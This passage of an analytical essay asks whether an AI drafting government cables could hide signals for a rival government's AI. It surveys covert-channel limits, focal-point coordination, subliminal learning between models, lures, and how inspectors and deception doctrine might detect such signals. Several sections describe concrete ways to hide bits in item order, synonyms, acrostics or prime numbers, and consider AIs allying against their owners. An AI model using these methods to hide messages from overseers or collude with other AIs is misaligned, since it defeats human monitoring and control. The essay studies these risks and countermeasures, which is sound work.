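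Real cables are harder to analyse than those in Cachin's model because nobody knows the exact probability of each innocent cable. The inspector can estimate these probabilities from past traffic, but if the same AI drafted that traffic, it may already contain hidden signals. Cables that officials wrote themselves would be less likely to contain them, but would also differ from the AI's cables in many ways unrelated to hidden signals.

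### Why more traffic helps less than it seems

Sending more messages gives a sender more places to hide something, but it also gives the inspector more evidence. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves that, for a radio signal in random noise, the number of bits a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the number of times the channel is used. A hundred times the traffic therefore allows about ten times the hidden bits. A sender who tries to exceed this rate for long will either almost certainly be caught or send something the receiver can't decode without errors.

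Over n uses of a noisy channel, the total power of the noise varies by chance by an amount proportional to √n. An inspector who measures the total power will notice a hidden signal unless the signal's own total power is within that variation. A weak signal carries information roughly in proportion to its power, so the number of bits the sender can hide also grows as √n. If a sender can hide 10 bits in 10,000 uses, a million uses will allow about 100, and the rate falls from one hidden bit per 1,000 uses to one per 10,000.

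This "square-root law" depends on several assumptions. The inspector's reception must be noisy. The sender and receiver normally need to share a secret beforehand, and *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that on common kinds of digital channel its length also has to grow roughly as √n. They can manage without one if the receiver hears the sender more clearly than the inspector does. That would rarely be true of a cable, since its inspector has the exact text and the receiving AI may have a translation or a summary. (Whether two AIs that have never been in contact could do without a shared secret is a separate problem.)

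A sender can also hide more bits if the inspector doesn't know when to listen. In *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, Bash and colleagues let the sender choose one secret time slot out of T. The inspector has to watch every slot, and the more noisy slots there are, the louder the loudest will be by chance, so the alarm threshold has to be higher. The number of hidden bits can then grow as √(n log T), up to a limit proportional to n. The gain is modest, since going from a thousand possible slots to a million doubles log T and so allows only about 1.4 times as many bits.

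The law does not apply to some channels. The 2019 survey mentions one in which the sender hides information in the timing of items passing through a queue. If the sender and receiver share enough secret key, the number of hidden bits can grow in direct proportion to the traffic. An AI that schedules messages would have similar control over timing, but might not have the key.

Text may also escape the square-root law. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) derives the law by limiting relative entropy, the same quantity that Cachin used. For digital channels, its proof assumes that the sender cannot imitate silence exactly by mixing the other available signals. But an AI that normally uses two phrases equally often can let hidden bits decide which one it uses, and if those bits look random, its choices will match its normal pattern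 exactly. It could then hide one bit in every cable indefinitely, and an inspector counting phrases would never detect it. The square-root law is therefore a poor reason for confidence about written messages, because it describes a sender who has to add a signal to the noise, while a writer has to choose some phrase anyway.

### Removing the sender's choices

All these channels work only if the sender can choose between messages the inspector considers equally acceptable, so the remedy is to remove that choice. For signatures, Anderson recommends a fully deterministic scheme such as RSA, in which each message has only one valid signature. The signer then has no random number to replace with a hidden message.

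Desmedt found a remedy for schemes that need random numbers. His inspector takes part in the exchange instead of only reading it, and mixes its own random number with the sender's. For example, suppose the sender picks 7 as a hidden signal. The inspector secretly adds a random digit, in this case 5, and passes on only the last digit of the total, which is 2. Every digit was equally likely to arrive, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's choice. Desmedt's system multiplies large numbers and has the receiver question the sender, so that the receiver can still confirm who sent the message.

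For signatures, the sender must commit to a number by handing it over in encrypted form before learning the inspector's number. Otherwise, the sender could wait for the inspector's number and then choose their own to produce the desired result.

For treaties, Desmedt suggested that the country hosting a monitoring post could act as the inspector. The host cannot pass off a forged message as genuine, so the other side only has to trust it not to help set up a hidden channel, which the host has strong reason to prevent. Desmedt also thought that two inspectors who distrusted each other could share the work.

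A sender can still convey one bit by breaking off the exchange halfway, but the inspector sees this and can punish it. The sender can also hide information in the choice of public key at the start, although a key that never changes can hold only a little. Small variations in timing or in the radio signal itself can carry a message too, and they need a different remedy, which Simmons had already proposed.

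### Why prose leaves more choices

The silo report was about as easy to inspect as a message can be. Its content was a yes or a no, and once the signature was fixed, nothing else in the message could vary, so Simmons's inspector could check that each message was "precisely what he expected". Data from sensors monitoring a nuclear test ban was harder to inspect, because no inspector could know in advance exactly what a seismometer would record. Anderson puts the sensors' output at around 100 million bits a day, signed with RSA. The signature would leave no room for a hidden message, but if a rigged sensor could alter one bit in a million of the data without anyone noticing, it could send 100 hidden bits a day.

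Prose has no single expected text. The five items in the ministry's cable about visas, hotels and the frigate can come in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and a free choice among 120 carries almost seven bits. If the cable has 300 words and one in ten has an equally good synonym, the choice of words adds another 30 bits. A short, routine cable can therefore carry about 37 bits, and ten would be enough to name a silo. A form with numbered boxes and a fixed list of permitted answers would remove most of those bits.

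These figures are upper limits. Translation would erase some of the synonyms, and others would be so unusual for the ministry that a statistical test might detect them. The receiving AI would also have to know which choices to look at. But the sending AI needs only a few choices to survive. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 found that some language models can hide information in the text they write.

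An inspector can destroy a signal hidden in a text's wording by rewriting the text, without knowing what the signal means. Anderson and Fabien Petitcolas recount in *On the limits of steganography* (1998) that twentieth-century postal censors deleted the X's that lovers put in letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments, and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?", which showed that the original wording had carried a signal.

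Rewording is harder to apply to government messages than to a telegram about a father, because a synonym in a diplomatic cable may change the policy. It also matters who does the rewording, because if the ministry gives the job to a second AI, that AI chooses the final words.

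## Could two AIs with no earlier contact share a code?

A routine cable may have room for 37 hidden bits, but they are useless to a receiving AI that doesn't know which choices carry them or what they mean. Lauwers and London had agreed on his security check before he left England, but two AIs working for rival governments would have no such agreement, and inspectors could read everything one wrote for the other.

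### Talking in front of an eavesdropper

Game theory gives a reason to think such a signal can't work. *A Simple Model of Secure Public Communication* (Vartiainen, 2009) describes a game with two partners, Alice and Bob, and an eavesdropper, Eve. Alice and Bob first send messages that all three can read. Then each player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices. Alice and Bob win a prize if they choose the same action and Eve chooses a different one. If all three choose the same action, Eve wins instead.

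In the basic version, the players have unlimited computation and know one another's strategies. Suppose Bob's rule is to choose action 7 when Alice says "tea". Eve hears "tea" and chooses 7 as well. She can always apply Bob's rule herself, so Alice can't inform Bob without also informing Eve. The best the partners can do is gamble between two actions and hope that Eve guesses wrong, and they win the prize this way a quarter of the time.

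Here, a ministry's inspector takes Eve's place and the receiving AI takes Bob's. An inspector who could work out how the receiving AI interprets the order of five items could interpret the order too. The sending AI therefore needs the receiving AI to know or notice something the inspectors don't, or it needs the inspectors to decide that the work isn't worth doing.

A slight reluctance on Eve's part is enough to let the partners communicate. In the second version of the model, each response a player prepares in advance lowers that player's payoff by the same small amount. The possible actions form a grid of, say, ten rows and ten columns. Alice announces a row at random, Bob announces a column at random, and both choose the square where the two cross. Alice knows her own row beforehand, so she prepares only ten responses, one for each column Bob might name. Bob also prepares ten, but Eve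 would need 100 to be sure of following them.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 and each response costs just over $1. Each extra response gives Eve one more chance in 100 of winning, which is worth only $1, so she has no reason to try. Alice and Bob pay a little over $10 each and keep their secret. If the cost per response falls to just over one cent, they can keep Eve out with a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, for about $1 each. The partners therefore do better as responses get cheaper, but if responses are free, they can't keep any secrets.

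This would not help an AI that could send a cable but not receive a reply, because the partners' advantage depends on Bob speaking as well as Alice. If Bob kept silent, he would have to prepare a response to every message Alice might send, exactly as Eve would. The receiving AI would therefore have to put a message of its own into its government's traffic, and that message would have to reach the sending AI, which drafts cables and normally reads no intercepts. Vartiainen also assumes, as game theorists usually do, that the players know from the start which grid they are using. Two AIs that had never been in contact would have to arrive at the same scheme separately.

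AI agents can sometimes hold a hidden conversation without a secret agreed in advance, according to theoretical work from 2026 cited in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026).

### What both AIs might find obvious

Strangers can sometimes make the same choice without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a choice a focal point, meaning one that each party picks because they expect the other to. In informal tests described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), he asked people to name heads or tails and told them they would win if a partner named the same. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails, so any two of them would have matched about three times in four, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random. In another test, eight people with a map imagined that they and a partner had parachuted into the area, far apart, and had to meet without communicating.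 Seven chose the bridge.

A good focal point is usually the only one of its kind. Schelling asked people to choose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads. The 11 who chose the house would all have met, but the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one.

However, sharing a code is harder than meeting at a bridge. To use the order of five items as a code, the two AIs would have to agree that the order matters, and then on what each of the 120 possible orders means. If they had a 50% chance of agreeing on each of these two points (an invented and generous figure), they would succeed one time in four, assuming the receiving AI had already picked out the right cable.

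Some signals need no prior agreement because the receiving AI can work out their meaning unaided. Suppose the sending AI headed the five items in the ministry's cable "Backlog of visas", "Lodging for the trade delegation", "Updated flight for the minister", "Frigate's port visit" and "Further press cuttings". The initials spell BLUFF. Any AI trained on public text will have seen many acrostics and might well spot this one. But an official might too, and a simple program could check every cable for initials that form a word. Making a signal easier for an unfamiliar AI to notice is likely to make it easier for an inspector to notice as well.

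The sending AI would do better to use something that is obvious to another AI but not to people. Schelling noted that what stands out depends on "who the people are". Ordinary people lost in a circular area might go to its centre, he wrote, but only someone who knew mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Two mathematicians could therefore choose the same meeting place while watchers who didn't know mathematics could not predict it.

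It is not clear how much people need a common background to coordinate without communicating. Abitbol (2009), in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, put versions of Schelling's questions to 199 people from 45 countries. Only 69 percent chose heads, compared with 86 percent in Schelling's group, and 25 percent went to the bridge. But 83 percent divided $100 into two equal piles, close to the 88 percent in Schelling's group. The weaker results may not be due to culture, because Abitbol found no significant differences between the cultural groups' choices. The participants also answered online, where nobody could clarify the questions, and Schelling's figure for the bridge comes from only eight people. The mixed group still did better than chance, so people with little in common can share some focal points, particularly simple mathematical ones.

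Language models have focal points too. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, they told each model that it would score only if it chose the same answer as another language model. The models often coordinated at least as well as people, and models from the same family agreed most.

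One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing what someone else would choose mostly picked 2000, while many of the models picked 1979, the only prime. This is close to what a sending AI would need, since few officials would notice that a reference number in a cable was prime. But a prime number carries no message such as "my government is bluffing". At most it might suggest to the receiving AI that another AI had written the cable for an AI reader, though a prime could also appear by chance, since nearly one in six three-digit numbers (143 of 900) is prime.

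Many of the models' other choices were cruder. The models often chose the first option in the list, sometimes on the grounds that another model would probably do the same. That fails when the two lists are in different orders. When Aharon and colleagues let one model reason for longer, it produced more elaborate justifications but often chose the first option anyway. The models were also playing an explicit matching game with only a few options. A receiving AI would have many cables and nothing in particular to indicate that any of them contained a puzzle.

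Ordinary detail, which makes up almost all of a diplomatic cable, can also hide a focal point. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax bill without talking, and 12 out of 16 split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most people split it equally.

### Models trained on other models' output

Two AIs might have more in common if one had learned from the other. In April 2026 Alex Cloud and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* on what they call subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) explains that they told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to prefer a particular animal or tree, such as owls, and had this "teacher" produce only numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student later named the teacher's favourite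 more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. A student could also pick up a teacher's tendency to give harmful answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on smaller models that anyone can download. Each teacher continued number sequences 30,000 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted answers and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, a student built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers. A student trained on ordinary numbers did so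 in 0.06 percent.

An inspector would have had little chance of spotting the difference in the numbers. A statistical classifier for distinguishing a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. But the effect was almost absent in Ministral, one of the three models, and some Qwen students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than before.

Subliminal learning is the closest these experiments come to a message that one AI can receive and an inspector can't see. However, the student acquires a preference because training on thousands of examples changes it, not because it reads the numbers and understands them. An AI that only reads an intercepted cable does not change in this way. The student also acquires a disposition, such as a preference for owls, rather than information about a government's intentions.

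Later work has extended the range of these dispositions but still relies on training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27 percent to 60 percent after training on a teacher's unrelated output. The researchers found no system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before it answers) that worked as well.

The distinction would matter less if an intelligence agency trained its AI on the traffic it intercepted. At the State Department's 2023 rate of 6,300 cables a day, 10,000 examples would take less than two days to collect. If an AI had drafted the cables and the agency's AI had started from the same base model, the training might pass on some of the drafting AI's dispositions. The effect might be weaker than with lists of numbers, because cables are much more varied. The drafting AI still couldn't send a particular message, but the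 two AIs could become more alike, and so find more of the same things obvious.

A shared base model seems essential, or nearly so. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would pass between the models Qwen and OLMo, and found that they did not in either direction. The largest change in the expected direction was a rise from 11.9 to 13.2 percent, and a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo that preferred tigers named tigers less often than before.

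Rival governments' AIs do share some history. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the output of OpenAI and Anthropic models. For example, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. A longer version of the report, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), describes a university with close links to the weapons industry that used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a system that classifies social media posts. A receiving AI that sorts intercepts would do a similar job.

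These systems learned from American models' output but did not start out as copies of them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a civilian example. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train a version of Qwen. Since Qwen and o1 are different models, the results for OLMo suggest that no hidden preferences would pass between them. Qwen could still imitate what the answers openly contained, such as ways of reasoning and turns of phrase. That might give it some of o1's focal points, but this is a guess.

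People also disagree about how much large-scale training on American models' output has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, data and model design. The two countries' AIs would have much more in common if both governments built on the same published model, which either could download without the other's help.

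### What the inspectors could know too

Even AIs with the same base model might come to differ, because an agency would probably give its AI specialised training, which can have odd side effects. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained Qwen on the number sequences of animal-loving teachers, the share of its answers that properly named a favourite animal fell from about 99 percent to about 50 percent. Training on military intercepts might similarly change what a receiving AI notices, in ways the sending AI would not know. Translation would be another obstacle. BLUFF would disappear in Chinese, though a prime reference number would survive.

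The inspectors could use AI too. A ministry could show a finished cable to another copy of its sending AI, or to published models from the rival's country, and ask what stands out. The results from Aharon and colleagues suggest that models from the sending AI's own family would be the best at guessing its choices, although a copy might also have the same reasons not to report a signal. The sending AI's information about the enemy's AI comes only from its training and from the files its owners give it, and the inspectors can consult the same files.

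The inspectors' more likely problem is that, like Eve, they might be able to follow a signal but decide that looking for it is not worth the effort, especially with thousands of cables going out every day. But the receiving AI would have to search the same cables, and unlike inspectors who had been warned about hidden signals, it might have no reason to start looking.

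## Why would the enemy's AI believe the signal or answer it?

Suppose the receiving AI works out that the order of the five items in the ministry's cable means "my government is bluffing about the islands". It still has to decide whether to believe this, and what to do if it does.

### Would the two AIs want to ally?

AIs with different goals might still ally against humans if both wanted something humans control and could gain more by sharing it than by helping the humans keep it. Each would need a reason to trust the other, and very capable AIs might have two. First, if good reasoning leads to the same conclusions wherever it starts, an AI could predict the other's choice from its own without any prior agreement, and would expect to be cheated if it decided to cheat. Second, AIs that could write down their values precisely might build a joint successor that served both, and check it before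 handing over control. Humans could not join either arrangement, because they don't reason as the AIs do and could not check the successor.

One version of the argument doesn't require superintelligence. Colonial powers that hated each other still divided up territory at the expense of the people who lived there, partly because they talked to each other far more often than to those people. A local leader who tried to play them off against each other would probably have found that they had already exchanged information.

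But for AIs that work for rival governments, the colonial comparison suggests the opposite. Their only contact might be a few dozen hidden bits sent one way in a cable, while each deals with its owners all day. Neither can inspect the other's code. The remaining possibility is that their reasoning might converge, but the evidence for this is thin so far. In the experiments on focal points, models often agreed only because they both picked the first option on a list, which is little evidence that either would keep a bargain.

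The opposing view is that AIs will fight among themselves, as groups of humans do, with people on each side. An AI is misaligned only in relation to somebody. One that served North Korea faithfully would be aligned with Pyongyang and misaligned with Washington, and it would have no particular reason to side with an American AI. This view seems more likely to be right about AIs that governments have chosen and trained to serve them. Two AIs that have both already turned against their owners could still make a pact, as happens in *AI 2027*.

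A receiving AI that was loyal to its owners would report the signal. Even a disloyal one might report it, because exposing a foreign AI would help it earn its owners' trust. Whether this would matter to the sending AI depends on what it wanted. If it hoped to prevent a war by revealing that a threat was empty, it would need a loyal receiver to tell the people making the decisions. But if it was proposing a pact against both governments, the report would give the rival's officials evidence of the sender's disloyalty.

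### Cheap talk with two audiences

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that a speaker gives up nothing to make, that nobody can verify and that bind nobody. The order of five items in a cable is a clear example. People can still believe such a claim if they think the speaker has no reason to lie, but the speaker's motives become harder to judge when somebody else is listening. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when a sender can be honest with two receivers at once.

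In this model, the sender knows which of two states the world is in. Neither receiver knows, and each has to choose between two actions, one of which is right in each state. When a receiver chooses the right action, the sender gets a payoff, which is negative if the sender would have preferred a mistake. A wrong action gives the sender nothing. The sender can therefore be honest with one receiver in private if the sender's payoffs from that receiver are at least zero in both states. If both receivers are listening, the sum of the sender's payoffs from the two has to be at least zero in each state.

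The bluff about the islands fits this model. Suppose the sending AI wants the receiving AI to know the truth, but wants the rival's officials to take the threat seriously whether or not it is real. With invented numbers, its payoffs for telling the truth might be:

| The truth | From the receiving AI | From the rival's officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government is bluffing | 3 | −5 | −2 |
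| The government is serious | 3 | 5 | 8 |

In private, the sending AI would tell the receiving AI the truth in both states, because both payoffs are 3. If the officials will hear it too, admitting to a bluff lowers the AI's payoff by 2, while claiming to be serious doesn't lower it. The AI would then signal "serious" in both states, so nobody could learn anything from the signal. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the second audience ruins an honest relationship with the first. Their examples include summit meetings, which might turn into empty posturing if leaders had to make every statement in public.

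A second audience can also make a sender more believable. If the AI cared more about informing its counterpart, so that the first 3 became a 6, the total for a bluff would be 1, and the AI would tell the truth even with the officials listening. A politician who always wants votes can't convincingly promise support to liberals or conservatives in private, but may be able to when both are in the room, because pleasing one group then means losing the other's votes.

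For a sending AI with the payoffs in the table, the signal is worthless if the receiving AI reports it to its owners, because it is then in effect public. The receiving AI would also need to know the sending AI's payoffs to judge whether to believe the signal. Farrell and Gibbons assume that all the players know who is listening and what the sender wants, but two AIs that had never been in contact would know neither.

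The model always has another stable outcome, in which the receiver ignores the sender. If the receiving AI ignores the order of the items, the sending AI has no reason to put a signal in it, so the receiving AI is right to ignore the order. This can happen even when the sender would have been honest.

### What a secret act can prove

States sometimes convince one another in secret, through actions that demand more of them than words do. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, ask separately whether the other side can understand the message such an action sends and whether it has reason to believe it. They used declassified documents to study secret Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, and found that the local allies and the rival superpower noticed the aid and drew conclusions about how determined its sender was.

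The United States secretly armed rebels who were fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Carson and Yarhi-Milo give three reasons why an adversary would find programmes like this convincing. A government can't recover the money it spends on weapons, and it risks retaliation and political trouble at home. A government that was only pretending to care would be less willing to spend the money and take those risks.

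In the generally favourable *Article Review 76*, the political scientist O'Rourke (2017) points out that secret intervention usually costs less and carries less risk than open intervention, so an adversary could take it as a sign of weakness. By O'Rourke's count, the United States tried to change foreign governments secretly 66 times during the Cold War and openly only six times. In cases such as Guatemala in 1954, it acted secretly because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. O'Rourke also asks how an adversary would know that a secret operation was meant as a signal, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy.

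That last objection applies more strongly to a cable, because a reader has no reason to ask why a frigate's port visit comes fourth in a list. The Soviet Union had good reason to ask what a shipment of rifles to a rebel army meant, since the shipment was worth noticing whatever its purpose.

The sending AI would also find it hard to prove its sincerity through sacrifice. Reordering a list requires none, and the AI has no weapons or money of its own to commit. Its one serious risk is that its owners will discover the signal and retrain it or shut it down. This resembles the political risk a leader takes with a secret war, and it would be good evidence of sincerity if the receiving AI could see it. But the cable would look the same if officials had ordered the signal as a trick, in which case the AI that wrote it would run no such risk.

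### A real approach or a lure?

A lure is a fake approach that humans plant to see whether the other side's AI responds. It could tempt the receiving AI into revealing what it knows, or lead a government to stop trusting an AI that has done nothing wrong. An AI that finds a pattern in a cable therefore has to consider whether another AI is approaching it, humans have planted a lure, or the pattern is an accident.

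Suppose that, before it reads anything, 1 percent of situations contain a genuine approach by an AI, 2 percent a human lure and 97 percent neither. The pattern appears half the time when there is an approach or a lure, and once in 1,000 times when there is neither. All these figures are invented. In 100,000 situations they give the following results:

| Situation | Number | Number with the pattern | Share of all patterns |
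|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine approach by an AI | 1,000 | 500 | 31% |
| Human lure | 2,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Neither | 97,000 | 97 | 6% |

The pattern is strong evidence that somebody is sending a signal. It raises the chance of a genuine approach from 1 percent to about 31 percent and the chance of a lure from 2 percent to about 63 percent, so a lure is still twice as likely. If we ignore accidents, the receiving AI should answer only if it would gain more than twice as much from a genuine approach as it would lose by falling for a lure. An AI whose owners might shut it down for answering would need a very attractive offer.

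Better concealment doesn't help the receiving AI tell a genuine approach from a lure. If the pattern were so distinctive that it never appeared by accident, the chance of a genuine approach would rise only to a third. If the sending AI instead made its signal look more like ordinary traffic, so that the pattern appeared by accident once in 100 times, the chance would fall to about 20 percent. In both cases, a lure would remain twice as likely as a genuine approach, because an intelligence agency can have a loyal AI write its lures, perhaps even the same model that drafts the cables, and that AI could use any trick a disloyal one could think of.

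The figure of 2 percent may be too low, since lures are getting easier to make. Mulligan (2026) argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI makes it easier for people to invent secret sources and harder for agencies to detect the fakes. A language model can supply a false backstory, an endless stream of plausible reports, and fake photographs and documents that once required an intelligence agency's help. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who used to work for the CIA, is concerned with human agents who lie to the officers who run them. An agency planting fake signals in cables would have an easier task still, because it would not need a person to pose as a source.

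The side that plants the lures also chooses how many. If lures made up 10 percent of situations instead of 2 percent, the pattern would come from a genuine approach only about 9 percent of the time. Crooked Timber's *Gentlemen don’t read other gentlemen’s mail, yet again* (2023) applies this argument to espionage in general, claiming that if counterspies can produce misleading information most of the time, a spymaster never has a reason to believe one report over another, so spies are useless even when they are right. The general claim is too strong, since American codebreakers learned a good deal about the attack on Midway from messages that the Japanese had not written for them. The argument is much more persuasive when applied to a signal that somebody wrote for the enemy to find.

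Crooked Timber makes an exception for information that is very hard or damaging to fake. A sending AI might therefore add a true secret that the receiving AI could check and that would damage the sending government. If half of genuine approaches still contained the full signal, but agencies were willing to give away such a secret in only one lure in 20, there would be 500 genuine approaches for every 100 lures, an 83 percent chance that the approach was genuine. Agencies do sometimes give away true secrets to make a double agent convincing, so one in 20 may be too low. The secret would also have to fit into a few dozen bits, and until the crisis is over, nobody can check a claim that a government is bluffing.

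### Sending an answer back

If the receiving AI did believe the signal, it would have trouble answering, because what it writes may never leave its own agency. An answer would most likely have to pass through people. The receiving AI could slant a report so that its government did something slightly different, the sending government's spies or diplomats might notice, and the sending AI might eventually read about it in a briefing paper. Any of these people could unknowingly fail to pass the answer on, and whatever did arrive might be as hard to interpret as Moscow's behaviour during the 1969 alert.

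The receiving AI's owners would have their own reason to want no response, because acting on an intercept can reveal that somebody read it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, modelled this as a game between a target, who sends messages, and a spy, who may or may not be able to read them. In each round the target learns whether the situation is 0 or 1 and sends a message saying which, truthfully or not. The spy then picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a penalty equal to the square of the error. A spy who can't read the messages always picks ½, so picking anything else reveals that the spy is reading them.

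The target wants the spy to be wrong, but loses a little with each false message because it also confuses the target's own side. If that loss is 0.2 and the target is certain that the spy is listening, the target tells the truth only 60 percent of the time. The spy's average penalty is then 0.24 a round. A spy who hears nothing and always picks ½ would average 0.25, so the intercepts are almost worthless once the target has discovered the spy.

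A listening spy therefore sometimes picks ½ on purpose. Each time, the target becomes less suspicious and more inclined to be honest. Once the target puts the chance that the spy is listening at 20 percent or less, the target always tells the truth and the spy always acts on it. So the target would see a long quiet period if nobody was listening, but might also see one if a patient spy was waiting for something important.

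The sending AI would have the same difficulty interpreting silence. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the receiving AI has understood and believed its signal, and a 10 percent chance that an AI that had done so would manage to answer visibly. If no answer comes, the 50 percent estimate falls only to 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). The sending AI would have learned almost nothing, and each further attempt would give its owners another chance to catch it.

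The receiving AI might try to make its response look like luck. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, worked out how often a player with secret information can use it without losing contact with an opponent. The opponent estimates how often the player guesses correctly and breaks off contact if the estimate exceeds a limit. For example, an opponent might begin as if they had already seen one correct guess and three wrong ones, and stop if the estimate goes above one half. Two correct guesses bring it to exactly one half (three out of six), and a third in a row would end the game. From then on, the player has to make a deliberate mistake before each further success. Alternating this way indefinitely is worthwhile if the player values the next round at more than about 62 percent of the present one.

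Wang concedes that a real opponent might notice such a regular pattern of mistakes. A more basic problem with using the method to answer is that the sending AI has only its own government's information. If the government can't distinguish the answer from luck, the AI probably can't either, unless the two AIs have already agreed on what to look for.

People are not very good at hiding what they know for later gain. In *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains* (2023), Natalie Lee had people play two rounds of hide-and-seek in which some seekers could secretly see where their opponent was hiding. Many of them used the information too early, although waiting would have earned them more and they had predicted their opponents' behaviour fairly well. An AI might be more patient, which would make its answer to a signal harder to detect.

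### Could leaks make the two sides cooperate?

In a more hopeful line of theory, leaks help opponents cooperate without exchanging messages. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives an example with two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued costs a lot. Each firm discusses its decision in private, but there is some chance that the decision will leak and the other firm will sue as well.

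Suppose each of two firms can sue the other. Suing is worth $1 million, being sued costs $50 million, and a decision to sue leaks 5 percent of the time. A firm that plans to sue then expects to lose an extra $2.5 million because of leaks (0.05 × $50 million), which is more than the $1 million it would gain, so neither firm sues. If decisions leaked only 1 percent of the time, the expected loss would be $0.5 million and both firms would sue. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries may therefore benefit from spying on each other.

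The economist Akihiko Matsui had reached a related result for games that continue indefinitely. Matsui (1989), in *Information Leakage Forces Cooperation*, showed that even a small chance of leaked strategies can sustain cooperation between two players. As Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter (2019), in *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals’ Play under Incomplete Information*, summarise the set-up, there is a small, known chance at the start that one or both players will learn the other's complete strategy, meaning what that player would do in every round after anything that might happen. A player who learns it can then revise their own strategy. (Fan and colleagues call the game zero-sum, which is probably a slip, because players whose interests are completely opposed have nothing to gain by cooperating.)

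A leak of this kind can help because a strategy may contain an offer. If one player plans to cooperate for as long as the other does, a rival who reads the whole plan can see that the player will return cooperation and punish cheating. The rival doesn't have to rely on a promise, because the plan is what the player will do.

These assumptions don't fit two AIs that communicate through cables well. An intercepted cable might reveal one claim or one choice, but 37 bits could not describe what an AI would do in every possible future. The receiving AI also couldn't tell whether the cable reflected the sending AI's real strategy or a lure. If it did learn the strategy, it could change its own conduct, but its government would still decide policy. Either government might also replace its AI with a newer model long before a promise to cooperate next year took effect.

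A spy's errors can also remove the effect of a leak. Fan and colleagues discuss a game in which one firm sets its price and a spy reports it to a competitor. If the spy is always right, the first firm can raise its price and expect the competitor to follow, which benefits both. If the spy makes even rare mistakes and both firms know each other's costs, the competitor can work out in advance what the first firm will charge, so it treats any different report as a mistake. The first firm then has no reason to raise its price. The report matters again only if the competitor is unsure of the first firm's costs. Similarly, a receiving AI that was certain the sending AI was loyal would attribute any odd order of items to chance, however carefully the sending AI had chosen it.

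The two governments fit Matsui's assumptions better than their AIs do. The governments expect to deal with each other for decades, each knows that the other is listening, and each can change its policy when it learns something. Leaks might therefore help them cooperate, particularly if the intercepted traffic showed what each really intended. A government that filled its cables with false plans would weaken this effect, because its rival would have less reason to believe the true ones.

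## How could a government check messages written for its enemy?

An inspector can check ordinary cables for false statements and for details that serve no purpose. In messages meant to deceive an enemy, officials may have ordered both. The inspector therefore needs to know what the deception is for and who approved it, but military doctrine deliberately keeps most people from knowing.

### Who plans and approves a deception

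The US Army's manual on deception is *FM 3-13.4* (2019), which an article in Small Wars Journal (2026) still treated as current. Under the manual, a commander first states what advantage a deception should bring. A staff officer called the military deception officer then works out what the enemy would have to do, who on the enemy side could order it, and what that person would have to believe. For example, the deception might aim to make the enemy hold back its armoured reserve until 36 hours after an attack begins.

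The officer writes the false belief as a story, in the style of the enemy's own intelligence estimate, and divides it into events for the enemy to observe, such as a radio message. Each event has a number, and a schedule records what will happen, when, where and who controls it.

A commander two levels above the headquarters that proposed a deception plan has to approve it. NATO's *AJP-3.10.2* (2023), the alliance's doctrine on deception, gives the decision for larger operations to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who may delegate it. Planners are to consult a legal and a political adviser first. American lawyers check that a deception doesn't misuse a flag of truce or the Red Cross, or mislead Congress, the American public or the news media. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) describes strict rules for keeping the Marines' deceptive messages away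 from Americans. Lawyers checking for these problems have no particular reason to ask why a false supply report mentions tyres before fuel, even though the order could be a hidden signal to the enemy's AI.

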